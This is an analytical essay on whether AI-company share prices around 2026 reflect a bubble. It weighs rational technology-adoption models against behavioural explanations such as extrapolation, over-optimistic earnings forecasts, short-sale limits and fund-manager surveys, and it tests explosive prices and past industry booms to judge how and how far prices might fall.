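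Trading volume is weaker evidence about Anthropic than it was about the internet companies. On the first day, investors traded 857 million shares, or about 59 per cent of those that holders were free to sell. Heavy trading is normal on the first day of a popular listing, when investors who received shares at the offer price sell to those who did not. Turnover would have to stay high for months to be evidence for the resale option.

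### Why the theory fits the largest AI companies poorly

Most of the value of the AI boom is in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, whose shares are nearly all free to trade and easy to borrow. Pessimists often do not need to sell short, because a fund manager who dislikes Nvidia can hold 4 per cent of a portfolio in its shares when its weight in the index is 8 per cent. Since both optimists and pessimists then own some shares, the price reflects their average opinion, and the model of Hong and colleagues implies no overpricing.

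Short selling is limited even for these companies. Shorting 5 per cent of Nvidia in October 2026 would have meant a $300 billion bet, with unlimited losses if the price kept rising. A large error could therefore survive, but only if most of Nvidia's owners shared it.

New listings are also too small to explain a general fall in AI shares. At the offer price, the four releases of Anthropic shares due by early February are worth about $109 billion, less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's market value in October. Investors may sell other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, but $109 billion is small compared with the roughly $27 trillion in value that Goldman Sachs estimated AI-related companies had gained since late 2022.

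In the dot-com years, internet companies' share of trading was more than three times their share of the market's value. AI companies cannot repeat this within the S&P 500, because they make up about half of its value and three times that share would be more than 100% of trading.

Pessimism about AI companies is also fairly visible. Short interest rose in 14 of 16 AI stocks in early November 2026, even where prices rose, according to Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*. The venture capitalist Tunguz found that short interest was highest among companies that rent out AI computing, at a median of 16.8 per cent of the float. In Hong and Stein's model, crashes depend on traders not knowing how pessimistic other investors are, so published figures like these should make a sudden revelation of pessimism less likely.

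This explanation applies better to private AI companies, whose shares nobody can sell short, and to new listings whose shares are scarce or expensive to borrow. If the largest companies' shares are overpriced, it is more likely because most investors have overestimated future profits.

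## Over-optimistic forecasts and the investors who trade on them

The other half of the behavioural explanation is that most investors expect too much profit. This requires explaining why so many people would be wrong in the same direction and why better-informed investors would not correct the price.

One likely source of over-optimistic forecasts is extrapolation, which means expecting price rises or growth to continue because they have happened recently. Economists have studied investors who extrapolate share prices and analysts who extrapolate earnings.

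### How a price rise can feed itself

Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2015), in *Extrapolation and Bubbles*, model a share that makes a single payment after 50 quarters. News about the size of that payment arrives every quarter. In their main version, 30 per cent of investors are fundamental traders, who buy when the price is below their estimate of the share's value and sell when it is above. The other 70 per cent are extrapolators, who expect the price to keep rising at roughly its recent pace. Their expectation is called the growth signal:

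**new growth signal = 0.9 × old growth signal + 0.1 × latest price change**

The 0.9 comes from surveys of stock market investors' expectations. Extrapolators also notice when a share looks expensive, but they give this only about a tenth of the weight when deciding how much to buy. Nobody can sell short.

The boom starts with good news about the business. In the main example, news raises the expected payment from $100 to $118 over four quarters and then stops. The table shows the model's solution for this case, ignoring small differences between extrapolators.

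| Quarter | News about the payment | Fundamental value | Price | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $64 | $64 | Both groups |
| 2 | +$4 | $72 | $72 | Both groups |
| 4 | +$6 | $86 | $93 | Extrapolators only |
| 6 | None | $87 | $111 | Extrapolators only |
| 8 | None | $89 | $116 | Extrapolators only |
| 10 | None | $91 | $109 | Extrapolators only |
| 13 | None | $94 | $93 | Both groups |

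(Fundamental value starts well below $100 because investors want compensation for risk. It then rises by 90 cents a quarter even without news.)

The fundamental traders have sold all their shares by quarter 3, after which the boom speeds up. While they are in the market, a $1 increase in the growth signal raises the price by only $1.70, because they sell to the extrapolators. After they leave, the same increase raises it by $9. Each price rise then strengthens the growth signal, which raises the price again.

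The price keeps rising for a year after the last good news and peaks about 30 per cent above fundamental value. In quarter 8 it rises by only about 60 cents, when extrapolators had expected more than $4. The growth signal weakens, the price drops, and the drop weakens the signal further. By quarter 13 the share has lost a fifth of its peak price, without any bad news about the company.

If all extrapolators thought alike, they would have no reason to trade with each other. Barberis and colleagues therefore assume that each wavers a little between greed and fear, so the weight they put on the share's value usually moves between 7 and 13 per cent. In quarter 0 this wavering has no effect. At the peak, the share looks both very expensive and very likely to rise, so small changes in the weight lead to big trades. An extrapolator whose weight rises from 10 to 13 per cent sells about 70 per cent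 of their shares. Overpricing therefore causes disagreement in this model, the reverse of the resale models.

If the news is stronger, a "price spiral" can develop. The share becomes so expensive that about half of the extrapolators also sell all their shares. The most excited ones remain and bid the price even higher.

Large bubbles are rare in this model. The price exceeds fundamental value by more than $20 only about once in 50 years, and the gap lasts about nine months. Large bubbles require very good news for several quarters in a row, and the largest form when the news keeps getting better before it fades.

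The model also predicts that trading in an overpriced asset is heaviest after large price gains. Barberis and colleagues found this pattern in four booms. The correlation between trading and the previous year's return was 0.67 for utility shares around 1929, 0.71 for internet shares, 0.84 for US houses in the 2000s and 0.83 for an oil fund. In simulations of Scheinkman and Xiong's model of overconfidence, the correlation was close to zero.

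New investors also arrived during the internet boom. The number of mutual funds that owned Yahoo shares rose from 48 in December 1997 to 759 two years later, and the new owners of internet shares tended to favour recent winners in the rest of their portfolios. This does not show that they paid too much, and Barberis and colleagues leave open whether prices in such booms exceed fundamental value.

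### Growth forecasts that overreact

Investors can also extrapolate a company's growth. The share with a $1 dividend and a 9 per cent discount rate is worth $25 if its lasting growth rate is 5 per cent. If good news raises that rate to 6 per cent, the price should rise to $33. If investors instead conclude that growth will be 7 per cent, the price goes to $50, and it falls by a third when they discover the mistake.

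Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, looked for this error in analysts' forecasts of earnings growth over the next three to five years, using data on S&P 500 companies from the end of 1981. Rational forecasters are often wrong, but nobody can predict which way they will be wrong from what they knew at the time. Bordalo and colleagues therefore estimated this equation:

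**actual growth − forecast = b₀ + b₁ × latest revision + b₂ × previous forecast**

If forecasts are rational, b₁ and b₂ are zero. A negative b₁ means growth tends to fall short of forecasts after analysts raise them, which is a sign of overreaction.

For the index as a whole, b₁ was clearly negative. The estimate of b₂ was also negative, but too imprecise to rule out zero. For individual companies, both were clearly negative, even after accounting for anything that affected all companies in the same year.

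Optimism also came before poor returns. After an unusually large upward revision of one standard deviation, the index returned about 12 per cent less over the next five years. Forecasts for the next year or two did not predict low returns. This matters for Nvidia because the ratio that makes its shares look moderately priced uses earnings forecasts for only the next 12 months.

The tenth of shares for which analysts expected the fastest growth did worst, trailing the tenth with the slowest expected growth by an average of 5.5 percentage points a year. When the forecast for the whole index was 15.5 per cent a year, above its average of 12.2 per cent, the estimated gap widened to 23.5 points.

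Bordalo and colleagues found evidence that analysts do not simply choose a growth rate that justifies a share's current price. If they did, their forecasts would add nothing to what the price already shows, but the forecasts still predicted returns after controlling for the ratio of prices to dividends. Analysts also raised their forecasts after strong earnings growth, regardless of how share prices had moved.

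The evidence about returns on the whole market is less secure than it looks, because 34 years contain only about seven separate five-year periods. Iachan and Riva (2024), in *IBES and Market Returns*, used analysts' forecasts up to 2022 and found only limited evidence that they predict market returns. Earlier findings often weakened when they added other variables or more years. This criticism does not affect the more direct evidence of error, which is that growth disappoints after upward revisions.

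### Why informed investors may ride a boom

In the extrapolation model, fundamental traders leave the market when the share becomes too expensive. Real fundamental traders could instead bet that its price will fall, but they may earn more by holding the share for a while if they expect extrapolators to keep buying.

Suppose a fund owns a share priced at $120 and knows it is worth $100. If the boom lasts another month, the price will rise by 5 per cent to $126, and if the boom ends, the price will fall to $100. The fund gains $6 or loses $20, so holding the share is profitable on average if the chance of a collapse that month is below 23 per cent. At a price of $150, with the same 5 per cent rise, the chance must be below 13 per cent.

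Funds in this position need to guess when the others will sell. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier assume that funds notice the overpricing one after another, that no fund can bring the price down alone, and that none knows how many others have already noticed.

Suppose one of ten funds notices each month that a share is overpriced, and the price collapses once four have sold. If each waits three months after noticing, the fourth sale comes in month seven. By then seven funds know, and three of them still own the share. The price falls suddenly, although nothing has changed at the company. A public event such as a weak earnings report can end the boom sooner, even if it matters little, because it gives all the funds the same moment to sell. Xiong (2013), in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, cites this model alongside Hong and Stein's as an explanation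 of crashes.

Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the dot-com boom, then cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, avoiding much of the collapse. The study used reported shareholdings, which leave out short positions, so the funds' true exposure may have been smaller. Their timing suggests that they knew prices were too high. But skilled investors who thought the prices fair could have sold at the same time if they saw sooner than others that profits were weakening.

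### What fund managers thought and what they held

Bank of America surveys roughly 200 fund managers each month. A manager is overweight in shares when shares make up more of the portfolio than of its benchmark, and the net figure is overweight managers minus underweight ones. The 2025 results in the table come from Lloyds Bank's *Fund managers pile into tech stocks despite record overvaluation fears* (2025) and interactive investor's *AI fears fail to dent fund manager optimism*, and the 2026 results come from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

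| Survey | Opinion about AI | Net overweight in shares |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 41% said AI shares were in a bubble, 48% disagreed | 28% |
| October 2025 | 54% said they were in a bubble, 38% disagreed | Allocation at an eight-month high |
| June 2026 | 56% said AI shares were in a "boom", 21% in "euphoria" | 38% |
| August 2026 | 32% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk | 56%, the most since November 2021 |
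| September 2026 | 28% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk | 49% |

Between September and October 2025, more managers saw a bubble, yet managers as a group put more money into shares. Some may have bought despite seeing a bubble, hoping to profit while prices rose, but the buyers may instead have been managers who didn't see one.

An earlier survey avoids that problem. In August 2025, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Says Record Number of Investors See Stocks Overvalued* (2025), 91 per cent of managers called US shares overvalued, but only a net 16 per cent were underweight in them. The net figure is the percentage underweight minus the percentage overweight, so at most 58 per cent can have been underweight. If the same managers answered both questions, at least 33 per cent thought US shares overvalued but held them at or above their benchmark weight.

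These managers may have been waiting for a better moment to sell. They may also have feared falling behind the benchmark and losing clients, or thought US shares were expensive but still better than the alternatives. The survey does not show which of these motives they had.

In August 2026, Bank of America's strategists described AI as a bubble but advised clients to own AI shares, together with neglected assets that might rise in the bubble's final stage, as 张 reports in *最优“AI泡沫交易”*. They also advised betting against AI companies' bonds.

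Other answers point to shared optimism. Wallstreetcn reported that in June 2026 only 9 per cent of managers thought share prices fully reflected AI's benefits. By September, the same site reported, a net 33 per cent thought companies were investing too much, but 79 per cent did not expect the big cloud companies to announce cuts to their AI spending in 2026. The share who expected company profits to grow by 10 per cent or more over the next year was the highest since August 2021.

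Managers also bought technology shares after gains and sold them after losses, as extrapolators would. Their net overweight rose from 26 per cent in June to 37 per cent in early October, according to the financial website JRJ, and fell to 12 per cent in November, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). Rational investors would also have sold after bad news about profits.

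There is better evidence about what households own than about what they believe. 张 reports that Bank of America's private clients had record holdings of shares in August 2026. Surveys in earlier booms asked about beliefs as well. Barberis and colleagues cite a study by Greenwood and Shleifer, which found that investors expected higher returns after prices had risen, including during the internet boom.

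### Long-term growth forecasts in 2026

According to Yardeni Research, analysts in early May 2026 expected the earnings of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2 per cent a year over the long term, compared with 18.6 per cent at the peak of the dot-com boom. Lamont treats these figures as a warning in *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*. He calculates that since 1985 analysts have forecast average growth of about 13 per cent a year, while actual growth has been about 7 per cent.

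If earnings grew 20.2 per cent a year, they would be about 2.5 times as high after five years. If analysts are too optimistic by their usual 6 percentage points a year, earnings will be 23 per cent below that level. If growth only matches its average since 1985, they will be 44 per cent below it.

The usual 6 points of over-optimism need not make shares too expensive, because investors can learn to subtract them. The risk comes from forecasts rising above their normal level, since Bordalo and colleagues found that such rises tend to go too far. But a forecast of 20.2 per cent is so far above the average in their data that their estimates may be a poor guide to what happens next.

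The 20.2 per cent forecast is uncertain. Lamont points out that few analysts still publish long-term forecasts. In October 2025 a measure based on Bloomberg's data showed expected growth of 10 per cent a year, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Forecasts rose quickly in the following months, but differences in method may explain part of the gap between the two figures. For the technology sector alone, Montgomery Investment Management puts expected growth at a record 38 per cent a year, which would multiply earnings by five in five years.

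Some of the good news that fed this optimism came from rising asset prices. US accounting rules often require a company that owns part of another to count gains in the value of its stake as earnings. Acadian's *Waiter, there’s a P in my E* (2026), also by Lamont, cites a calculation that the earnings of S&P 500 companies grew by 28 per cent in the year to early 2026, but would have grown by about 16 per cent without $69 billion of such gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. The stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit in one quarter.

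Investors who mistake these gains for business growth may pay more for Amazon's shares because Anthropic's valuation has risen. This would be a feedback loop like the one in the extrapolation model. The loop probably affects the long-term forecasts less, because those are for operating earnings, which normally exclude such gains.

If AI shares are overpriced, over-optimistic growth forecasts are a more likely cause than extrapolation of past prices. The extrapolation model implies that a share's price rises faster than the news about its business justifies. Nvidia's price rose more slowly than its forecast earnings, so if Nvidia is overpriced, the forecasts must overstate either next year's earnings or how long they will last.

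### Separating error from bad luck

A high forecast is not necessarily a mistake. Lamont admits that he thought Tesla was absurdly overvalued in 2016, and that the company then grew fast enough over the next five years to justify its price. He also accepts that analysts may raise their forecasts to keep up with share prices. South Korean shares tripled in a year while their forward price-to-earnings ratio fell, which could have happened whether forecasts or prices rose first.

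Surveys have a similar weakness, because managers stake no money on their answers. Answers to the question about the biggest risk are especially easy to misread. A manager who names an AI bubble may think it unlikely but very harmful, and can sensibly still own AI shares.

If AI disappoints, most AI companies will miss their forecasts together, which could happen even if investors were rational but unlucky. Because the misses would share one cause, hundreds of them would provide little more evidence of over-optimism than a single miss.

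Comparing AI companies with each other would be more informative. Analysts raised their forecasts for some companies much more than for others. If analysts overreact, growth should fall furthest below forecast at the companies with the largest upward revisions, whether AI as a whole does well or badly. If the forecasts were rational, the size of the revision should not predict the error. Researchers could run this test with forecasts already on record, but the three-to-five-year forecasts of May 2026 cannot be checked until 2029 to 2031.

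Investors' expected returns could provide evidence sooner. If investors know that prices are high because they are accepting a low risk premium, they should expect low returns. Extrapolators expect high returns after prices have risen. In September 2026 managers in Bank of America's Asian survey expected shares in Asia outside Japan to return 6.3 per cent over the next 12 months, higher than in 89 per cent of past surveys, according to Wallstreetcn. That is closer to what extrapolators would expect, but the survey covers only one region, and a rise in the risk premium would also raise expected returns.

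Records that match each investor's forecasts with their trades would show who was riding the boom by buying AI shares for the next three months while expecting them to fall over five years. These investors are not making the same mistake as those who expect high returns over both periods.

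## Whether a fall can be foreseen

The two explanations differ most clearly on whether anyone can predict a fall. If share prices are rational, they already reflect what investors know, so public information cannot show that shares will lose money on average. If over-optimism has pushed prices too high, signs of the error should predict poor returns. Eugene Fama doubts that such signs exist. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tests his view using his definition of a bubble, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline".

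A fall can be likely even when prices are rational. Suppose a $100 share has a 60 per cent chance of falling to $70 and a 40 per cent chance of rising to $150. Its average future price is $102, so a sensible investor might hold it while expecting, more likely than not, to lose money. Rational investors may also accept a low risk premium, and then returns will be low. But they would not normally hold a risky share that they expected to earn less than a government bond. (Shares that insure them against losing their wages could be an exception.)

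### The tension in the ECB economists' argument

Andersson and colleagues call a correction "likely" even if current valuations are rational, but accept that boom-and-bust patterns can be identified only with hindsight. They rely on a 2009 model by Pástor and Veronesi, who describe its bubbles as "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". It is not obvious how a fall can be both unpredictable and likely.

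Whether a fall can be foreseen depends largely on whether investors already know that the economy will adopt the technology. In the earlier illustration, a share was worth $63 if the economy adopted the technology and $107 if it did not. The table shows what the share is worth just before the adoption decision, ignoring the premium for the risk of the decision itself.

| Chance of adoption | Price before the decision | Change if adopted | Change if not adopted |
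|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $98 | −36% | +9% |
| 50% | $85 | −26% | +26% |
| 80% | $72 | −12% | +49% |
| 95% | $65 | −3% | +64% |
| 100% | $63 | None | – |

In every row, investors who do not know the outcome expect no change in price on average. As a fall becomes more likely, the price drops in advance, so the remaining fall is smaller.

Someone who is sure of adoption while other investors give it a 50 per cent chance can expect a 26 per cent fall. But that person knows something the other investors do not. If everyone is sure, the price has already fallen to $63. From then on, investors should earn unusually high returns on average, because adoption has raised the risk premium.

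If it is already obvious that the economy will adopt AI, the model implies that the fall has already happened. Otherwise, the model gives no reason to expect prices to fall on average, and the ECB economists could predict a large fall only if they knew more about adoption than investors do. Their historical examples (railways, electricity, radio and the internet) do not give them that knowledge, because the economy adopted all of those technologies. And if Gutierrez and Ready are right about free timing, prices need not fall even if adoption is certain.

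Even when prices are rational, a large fall can be likely, but only if there is also a small chance of an enormous gain. For example, a 20 per cent chance of gaining 160 per cent would balance an 80 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. The option value of uncertainty can produce odds like these. Shareholders would then probably lose money, but selling would not leave them better off on average.

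The ECB prediction also has a weaker reading, because Andersson and colleagues describe the correction as a pullback, at some point in the future, from whatever level valuations have reached. Such a pullback is almost certain, but the same is true of any volatile share, and predicting it requires no model of technological revolutions. This weaker prediction may be enough for a regulator, who should prepare for a severe fall even if it is unlikely, but it does not help an investor decide whether to sell. Only the behavioural half of the argument gives a reason to expect losses on average.

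### What followed 40 industry booms

Greenwood and colleagues sorted US companies into 48 industries and looked for booms between 1928 and 2012. An industry qualified if its shares had at least doubled in two years, had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over that time, and had gained at least 50 per cent over five years. The five-year condition excluded most recoveries from a slump. A crash meant a fall of 40 per cent or more from any point in the next two years.

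Of the 40 booming industries, the 21 that crashed lost 42 per cent on average over the two years after they qualified, while the other 19 gained 46 per cent. The average return across all 40 was 7 per cent after one year and zero after two. The whole market also returned about zero over those two years, so the booming industries did no worse on average than other shares. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that Fama is right about average returns.

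Booming industries returned 10 percentage points less than riskless government debt over two years, whereas US industries normally return 21 points more. With so few booms, though, the shortfall could be due to chance.

Crashes were much easier to predict than average returns. A US industry had a 14 per cent chance of a crash in any two-year period. The chance was higher after a boom, and it rose with the size of the boom.

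| Minimum gain in two years, total and relative to the market | US booms | Ended in a crash | Average return over the next two years, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

The chance of another large gain did not rise in the same way. About a fifth of industries beat riskless debt by 40 per cent or more after a 50 per cent boom, and slightly fewer did after a 100 per cent boom. Higher volatility alone would have made both large gains and large losses more common.

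Even in the 21 booms that crashed, the warning came early, because prices rose another 30 per cent after the industry first qualified and took about six months to peak. Software companies qualified three times. Their shares gained 128 per cent in the two years after August 1978 and 42 per cent in the two years after October 1992. After March 1999 they rose another 59 per cent in 11 months, then fell 60 per cent.

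### Features of the booms that crashed

Greenwood and colleagues also compared what investors could have observed at the time an industry qualified.

| Average when the boom qualified | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that had recently listed or issued at least 5% more shares | 34% | 22% |
| CAPE of the whole US market | 25 | 19 |
| One-year change in the industry's volatility ranking, out of 100 | +9 | −3 |
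| Extra return of younger companies | +5 points | −2 points |
| Two-year gain minus first-year gain ("acceleration") | 123 points | 91 points |
| Trading volume ranking, out of 100 | 67 | 70 |

Heavy trading was common in all the booms, so it did not separate the two groups. This makes it a weaker sign of the resale option, at least on its own. Sales growth did not separate the groups either.

Rising volatility is the hardest of these features to explain rationally. Investors who see more risk should demand a higher return, so average returns should be higher after volatility rises, but they were lower. Rising volatility, share issues, strong gains by young companies and a high CAPE all predicted low returns relative to riskless debt over the next two years, even after a correction for testing 11 features at once.

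This is evidence of error, but not strong evidence. After the same correction, none of the features predicted how US industries would do relative to the market, though seven did in a second sample of 107 booms in 31 countries. The booms also overlap (four of the 40 belong to the dot-com years and another four to the late 1920s), so there are far fewer than 40 separate events. Greenwood and colleagues found it almost impossible to profit from any of these signs over one year.

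The AI boom had some of these features in 2026. CAPE was 41 at the start of October, far above the average for booms that crashed. Chip shares had accelerated very fast, gaining 97 per cent in less than six months. SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares on a huge scale, but the measure of share issues is based on the number of companies rather than dollars, so two listings barely affect it.

### Booms that did not end in a crash

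Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied about 40 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014 and reached a less alarming conclusion. He argues that stories about bubbles are misleading because people remember the booms that collapsed and forget the rest.

He found 72 cases in which a market at least doubled in a single year. Only three of them, in Argentina, Austria and Poland, lost at least half their value the next year, while six doubled again. Five years after the boom, 15 per cent of the 72 had fallen by more than half, and 27 per cent had at least doubled again. Of 460 markets that doubled over three years, 10 per cent had halved five years later, compared with 6 per cent of markets in general.

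Much of the gap between Goetzmann's results and those of Greenwood and colleagues comes from how they define a crash. Goetzmann compares the price when a rise qualified as a boom with the price one or five years later. Greenwood and colleagues count a fall from any later peak. By their rule, shares in precious-metal companies crashed after December 1979, although someone who bought them that month was 9 per cent ahead two years later. Only eight of the 40 industry booms left shareholders with half their money or less after two years.

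National markets are also better diversified than single industries, which makes them less likely to lose half their value. AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, so the AI boom falls somewhere between a single industry and a national market.

Goetzmann's figures matter most to someone thinking of selling early. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, doubled in 1602 and did not fall back to their old level until 1683. The figures are less reassuring to someone who bought near a peak.

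Neither count shows whether prices were rational. A rational market can crash often if the booms that continue are profitable enough, which was roughly the case in the US data.

### Tests for explosive prices

Another approach looks for bubbles in the path of a price. In a random walk, each change is unpredictable, whatever the price has done before. An explosive price grows faster the higher it gets. Economists tell the two apart by estimating an equation like this one, usually with the logarithm of the price:

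**change in price = α + β × previous price + noise**

If β is zero, the price follows a random walk. If β is clearly above zero, the price is explosive.

Bubbles can make share prices rise faster and faster because investors will knowingly hold an overpriced share only if the overpricing grows as fast as their required return. If they require 9 per cent a year, $10 of overpricing has to become $10.90 after one year and $11.88 after two. If fundamental value grows by only 5 per cent a year, the overpricing becomes an ever larger part of the price, so the price's growth rate increases.

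The most widely used test, developed by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, repeats this estimate over many periods that end on the same date. It takes the largest result and compares it with a threshold derived from simulated random walks. An explosive episode starts when the result rises above the threshold and ends when it drops back below.

Four recent studies apply tests of this kind to AI shares. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) and *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (Maghyereh and Awartani, 2025) test for explosive behaviour without adjusting for technological progress. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) allows for changing volatility. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first removes the estimated effect of technological progress.

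| Study | Sample | Explosive episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Nasdaq and seven large technology companies | Nasdaq and every company except Apple, December 2022 to January 2025 |
| Maghyereh and Awartani | 12 AI shares, January 2014 to January 2025 | 11 of the 12 at some point; Nvidia and Meta mainly after 2023 |
| Sarkar and Wells | 12 AI shares and the Nasdaq, mainly 2022 to 2026 | Nvidia from January 2024 to about September 2024; TSMC from September 2025, Micron from October 2025 and Alphabet, all continuing; none in the Nasdaq |
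| Chen and colleagues | Nasdaq, 1975 to 2025, and seven large technology companies | None in the Nasdaq in 2020–2025; Tesla and Apple among the companies |

Maghyereh and Awartani report testing the ratio of dividends to price, but two of their 12 companies, Amazon and Tesla, paid no dividends in the years they studied, so their results need particular care.

Sarkar and Wells explain why earlier tests find so many bubbles. A standard test assumes that price swings stay about the same size, so a burst of larger swings can look like explosive growth. An older test of this type classed 11 of their 12 companies as explosive in 2022–2026, but also 10 of 11 in 2018–2020, before the AI boom had begun. Their own test picked out six companies in the later period and only Tesla in the earlier one.

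The test's threshold is set so that about one random walk in ten would exceed it by chance. Among 12 companies that means roughly one false alarm, so six is well above the expected number. But AI shares tend to move together, so false alarms would probably come in groups, which makes the six results weaker evidence than they would be if the shares moved independently.

An explosive episode can end without a crash. Sarkar and Wells estimate that Nvidia's ended around September 2024, but its shares reached $147 that November and were worth far more by October 2026.

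### How real progress can look like a bubble

Chen and colleagues argue that real technological progress can make these tests detect bubbles where none exist. Suppose investors know that a new technology will bring a company an extra $100 in ten years. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, that payment is worth $42 today, $46 in a year and $50 in two years. Its value grows by 9 per cent a year just because the date is getting closer. A bubble would have to grow at the same rate, so a test that uses only prices cannot distinguish the two.

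To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues simulated a market with no bubble, in which a technology raises dividend growth for a time and then fades. The standard test should have mistakenly found a bubble in 5 per cent of the simulations. It found one in 93 per cent when applied to prices with the trend removed, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. Unlike real investors, those in the simulations know the technology's whole path in advance, so the size of the error in practice is uncertain.

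Their remedy is to use calmer years to estimate how the Nasdaq normally moves with three measures of technology: investment in information technology (IT), patents and productivity. They then work out the index level that these measures would justify during a boom, and test the gap between that level and the actual index.

For the dot-com years, the adjustment removed a brief signal in May 1996 but left an explosive episode from December 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted results showed no explosive episode in 2020–2025. On average, the Nasdaq was about 17 per cent below the level implied by the technology measures.

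That result offers limited reassurance, because a stock market boom can itself finance IT investment. If over-optimistic investors encourage companies to build data centres, the method counts the building as a reason for higher share prices. A 10 per cent increase in IT investment justifies a Nasdaq about 23 per cent higher in the estimates from 2006–2019, but only 4 per cent higher in those from 1975–1990. Because the estimated effect can be so large and varies so much between periods, the method could easily make prices in a real bubble look justified.

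Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They treat a positive result after adjustment as fairly strong evidence of a bubble, and a negative one only as a limit on how much explosive growth remains unexplained. Their test might also miss another technology bubble, because it barely detected the dot-com one. That result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it disappeared when they estimated the normal relationship from slightly different years.

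### Why a positive result does not settle the matter

An explosive price is compatible with both explanations. Micron makes a type of memory chip that AI systems need and that became scarce. Its share price could have accelerated because investors kept raising their profit forecasts for good reasons, because the return they required fell, or because extrapolators bought after each rise. Wang and Chen make the general point that tests for explosive prices can identify them but cannot prove that investors are irrational.

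The tests also cannot detect bubbles where Wang and Chen think they are most likely, such as in private AI developers and speculative data-centre projects, because these have no daily share price. The companies that Sarkar and Wells identify include some of the most profitable in the industry.

Price movements after an acceleration are more informative than the acceleration itself. Greenwood and colleagues found that faster acceleration made a crash more likely, which is consistent with both explanations. In their international sample, faster acceleration also predicted low average returns, which favours the behavioural explanation. In the US sample, that link was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

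An early warning may be of little use, as chip shares show. Sarkar and Wells date explosive growth at TSMC and Micron to the autumn of 2025. Anyone who sold chip shares then would have missed the gains of early 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index later fell, but on 19 October it was still about 50 per cent higher than at the start of the year.

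## How fast and how far prices fall under each explanation

Andersson and colleagues expect AI share prices to fall under either explanation, but write that prices can fall "even more sharply" when overconfidence fades. This does not necessarily follow from the models, because a higher risk premium can cut prices as fast and as far as the end of over-optimism can. The cause makes more difference to the returns shareholders can expect afterwards.

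### The ECB economists' three paths

The ECB economists sketch three paths for share prices during a technological revolution:

- Investors are rational and the technology succeeds, but the risk premium rises by more than higher profits can offset. Prices boom, then fall.
- Investors are rational, and profits grow fast enough to offset the higher premium.
- Overconfident investors bid prices above fundamental value. Prices fall when their confidence fades.

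The paths are stylised and are not forecasts of how far prices will fall. For the third path, the economists cite Scheinkman's *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* and Hong and Stein's *Disagreement and the Stock Market*, but they do not calculate how that path compares with the first.

One argument for their claim is that an overpriced share has further to fall. In the earlier illustration, a share was worth $107 without adoption and $63 with it, or 41 per cent less. If overconfident investors had bid the price up to $125, and their confidence faded just as the economy adopted the technology, the price would fall by half, to $63. But only part of that fall would be behavioural, and the rest would be rational. If confidence faded and the risk premium stayed the same, the price would fall only to $107, or 14 per cent.

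Prices could fall suddenly under either explanation, though several behavioural models specifically explain why they might. In Hong and Stein's model of crashes, a lack of buyers reveals that pessimists value the share even less than other traders had assumed. But fully rational traders set the price in that model, so the same process could speed up a fall that began with a rise in the risk premium. Under the rational explanation, prices could also fall suddenly if investors learned on a single day that the economy would adopt the technology.

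The ECB claim is therefore correct about what can happen, but it gives no reason to think that behavioural falls are usually worse.

### Four ways for prices to fall

Prices could fall in two ways under each explanation. In the rational explanation, investors may learn that exceptional growth is unlikely, or AI's risk may spread to the whole economy. In the behavioural explanation, disagreement among investors may fade, eliminating the resale option, or extrapolators may lose their enthusiasm once prices stop rising quickly.

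The table describes each mechanism on its own. The figures come from earlier examples and simulations with very different assumptions, so they cannot be used to rank the mechanisms by severity.

| | Uncertainty resolving | Risk becoming systematic | Disagreement fading | Extrapolation reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | News that rules out exceptional growth | Adoption by the whole economy becomes likely | Opinions converge, short selling gets easier or the float grows | Good news stops, so price rises slow down |
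| Profits during the fall | Usually disappointing | Still rising | Need not change | Need not change |
| Speed | As fast as investors learn | 2.7 years on average in the six-year simulations | Immediate if opinions converge at once | About five quarters |
| Depth | A third, or 60% if growth proves low | Half, on average, in the same simulations | 9% to 20% | 20% |
| Effect on other shares | Little | They fall too, but less | No prediction (one risky asset) | No prediction (one risky asset) |
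| Volatility | High at first, lower once investors know more | Rises, and peaks as prices reach their lowest point | High at first, then lower | High until fundamental traders return |
| Trading volume | No prediction (one investor) | No prediction (one investor) | Heavy at first, then dries up | Heavy near the peak, then a short burst during the fall |
| Returns afterwards | Ordinary | Higher than before | Ordinary | Ordinary, or slightly better after a small overshoot |

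The second column assumes a preset date for deciding whether to adopt the technology. Gutierrez and Ready found no fall in prices in the main version of the model when the date is chosen within the model.

The table has no separate column for over-optimistic profit forecasts because a fall that corrected them would look much like the fall in the first column. In both cases, profits would disappoint and investors would lower their estimates of growth, so an observer could not easily tell whether the earlier estimates had been reasonable.

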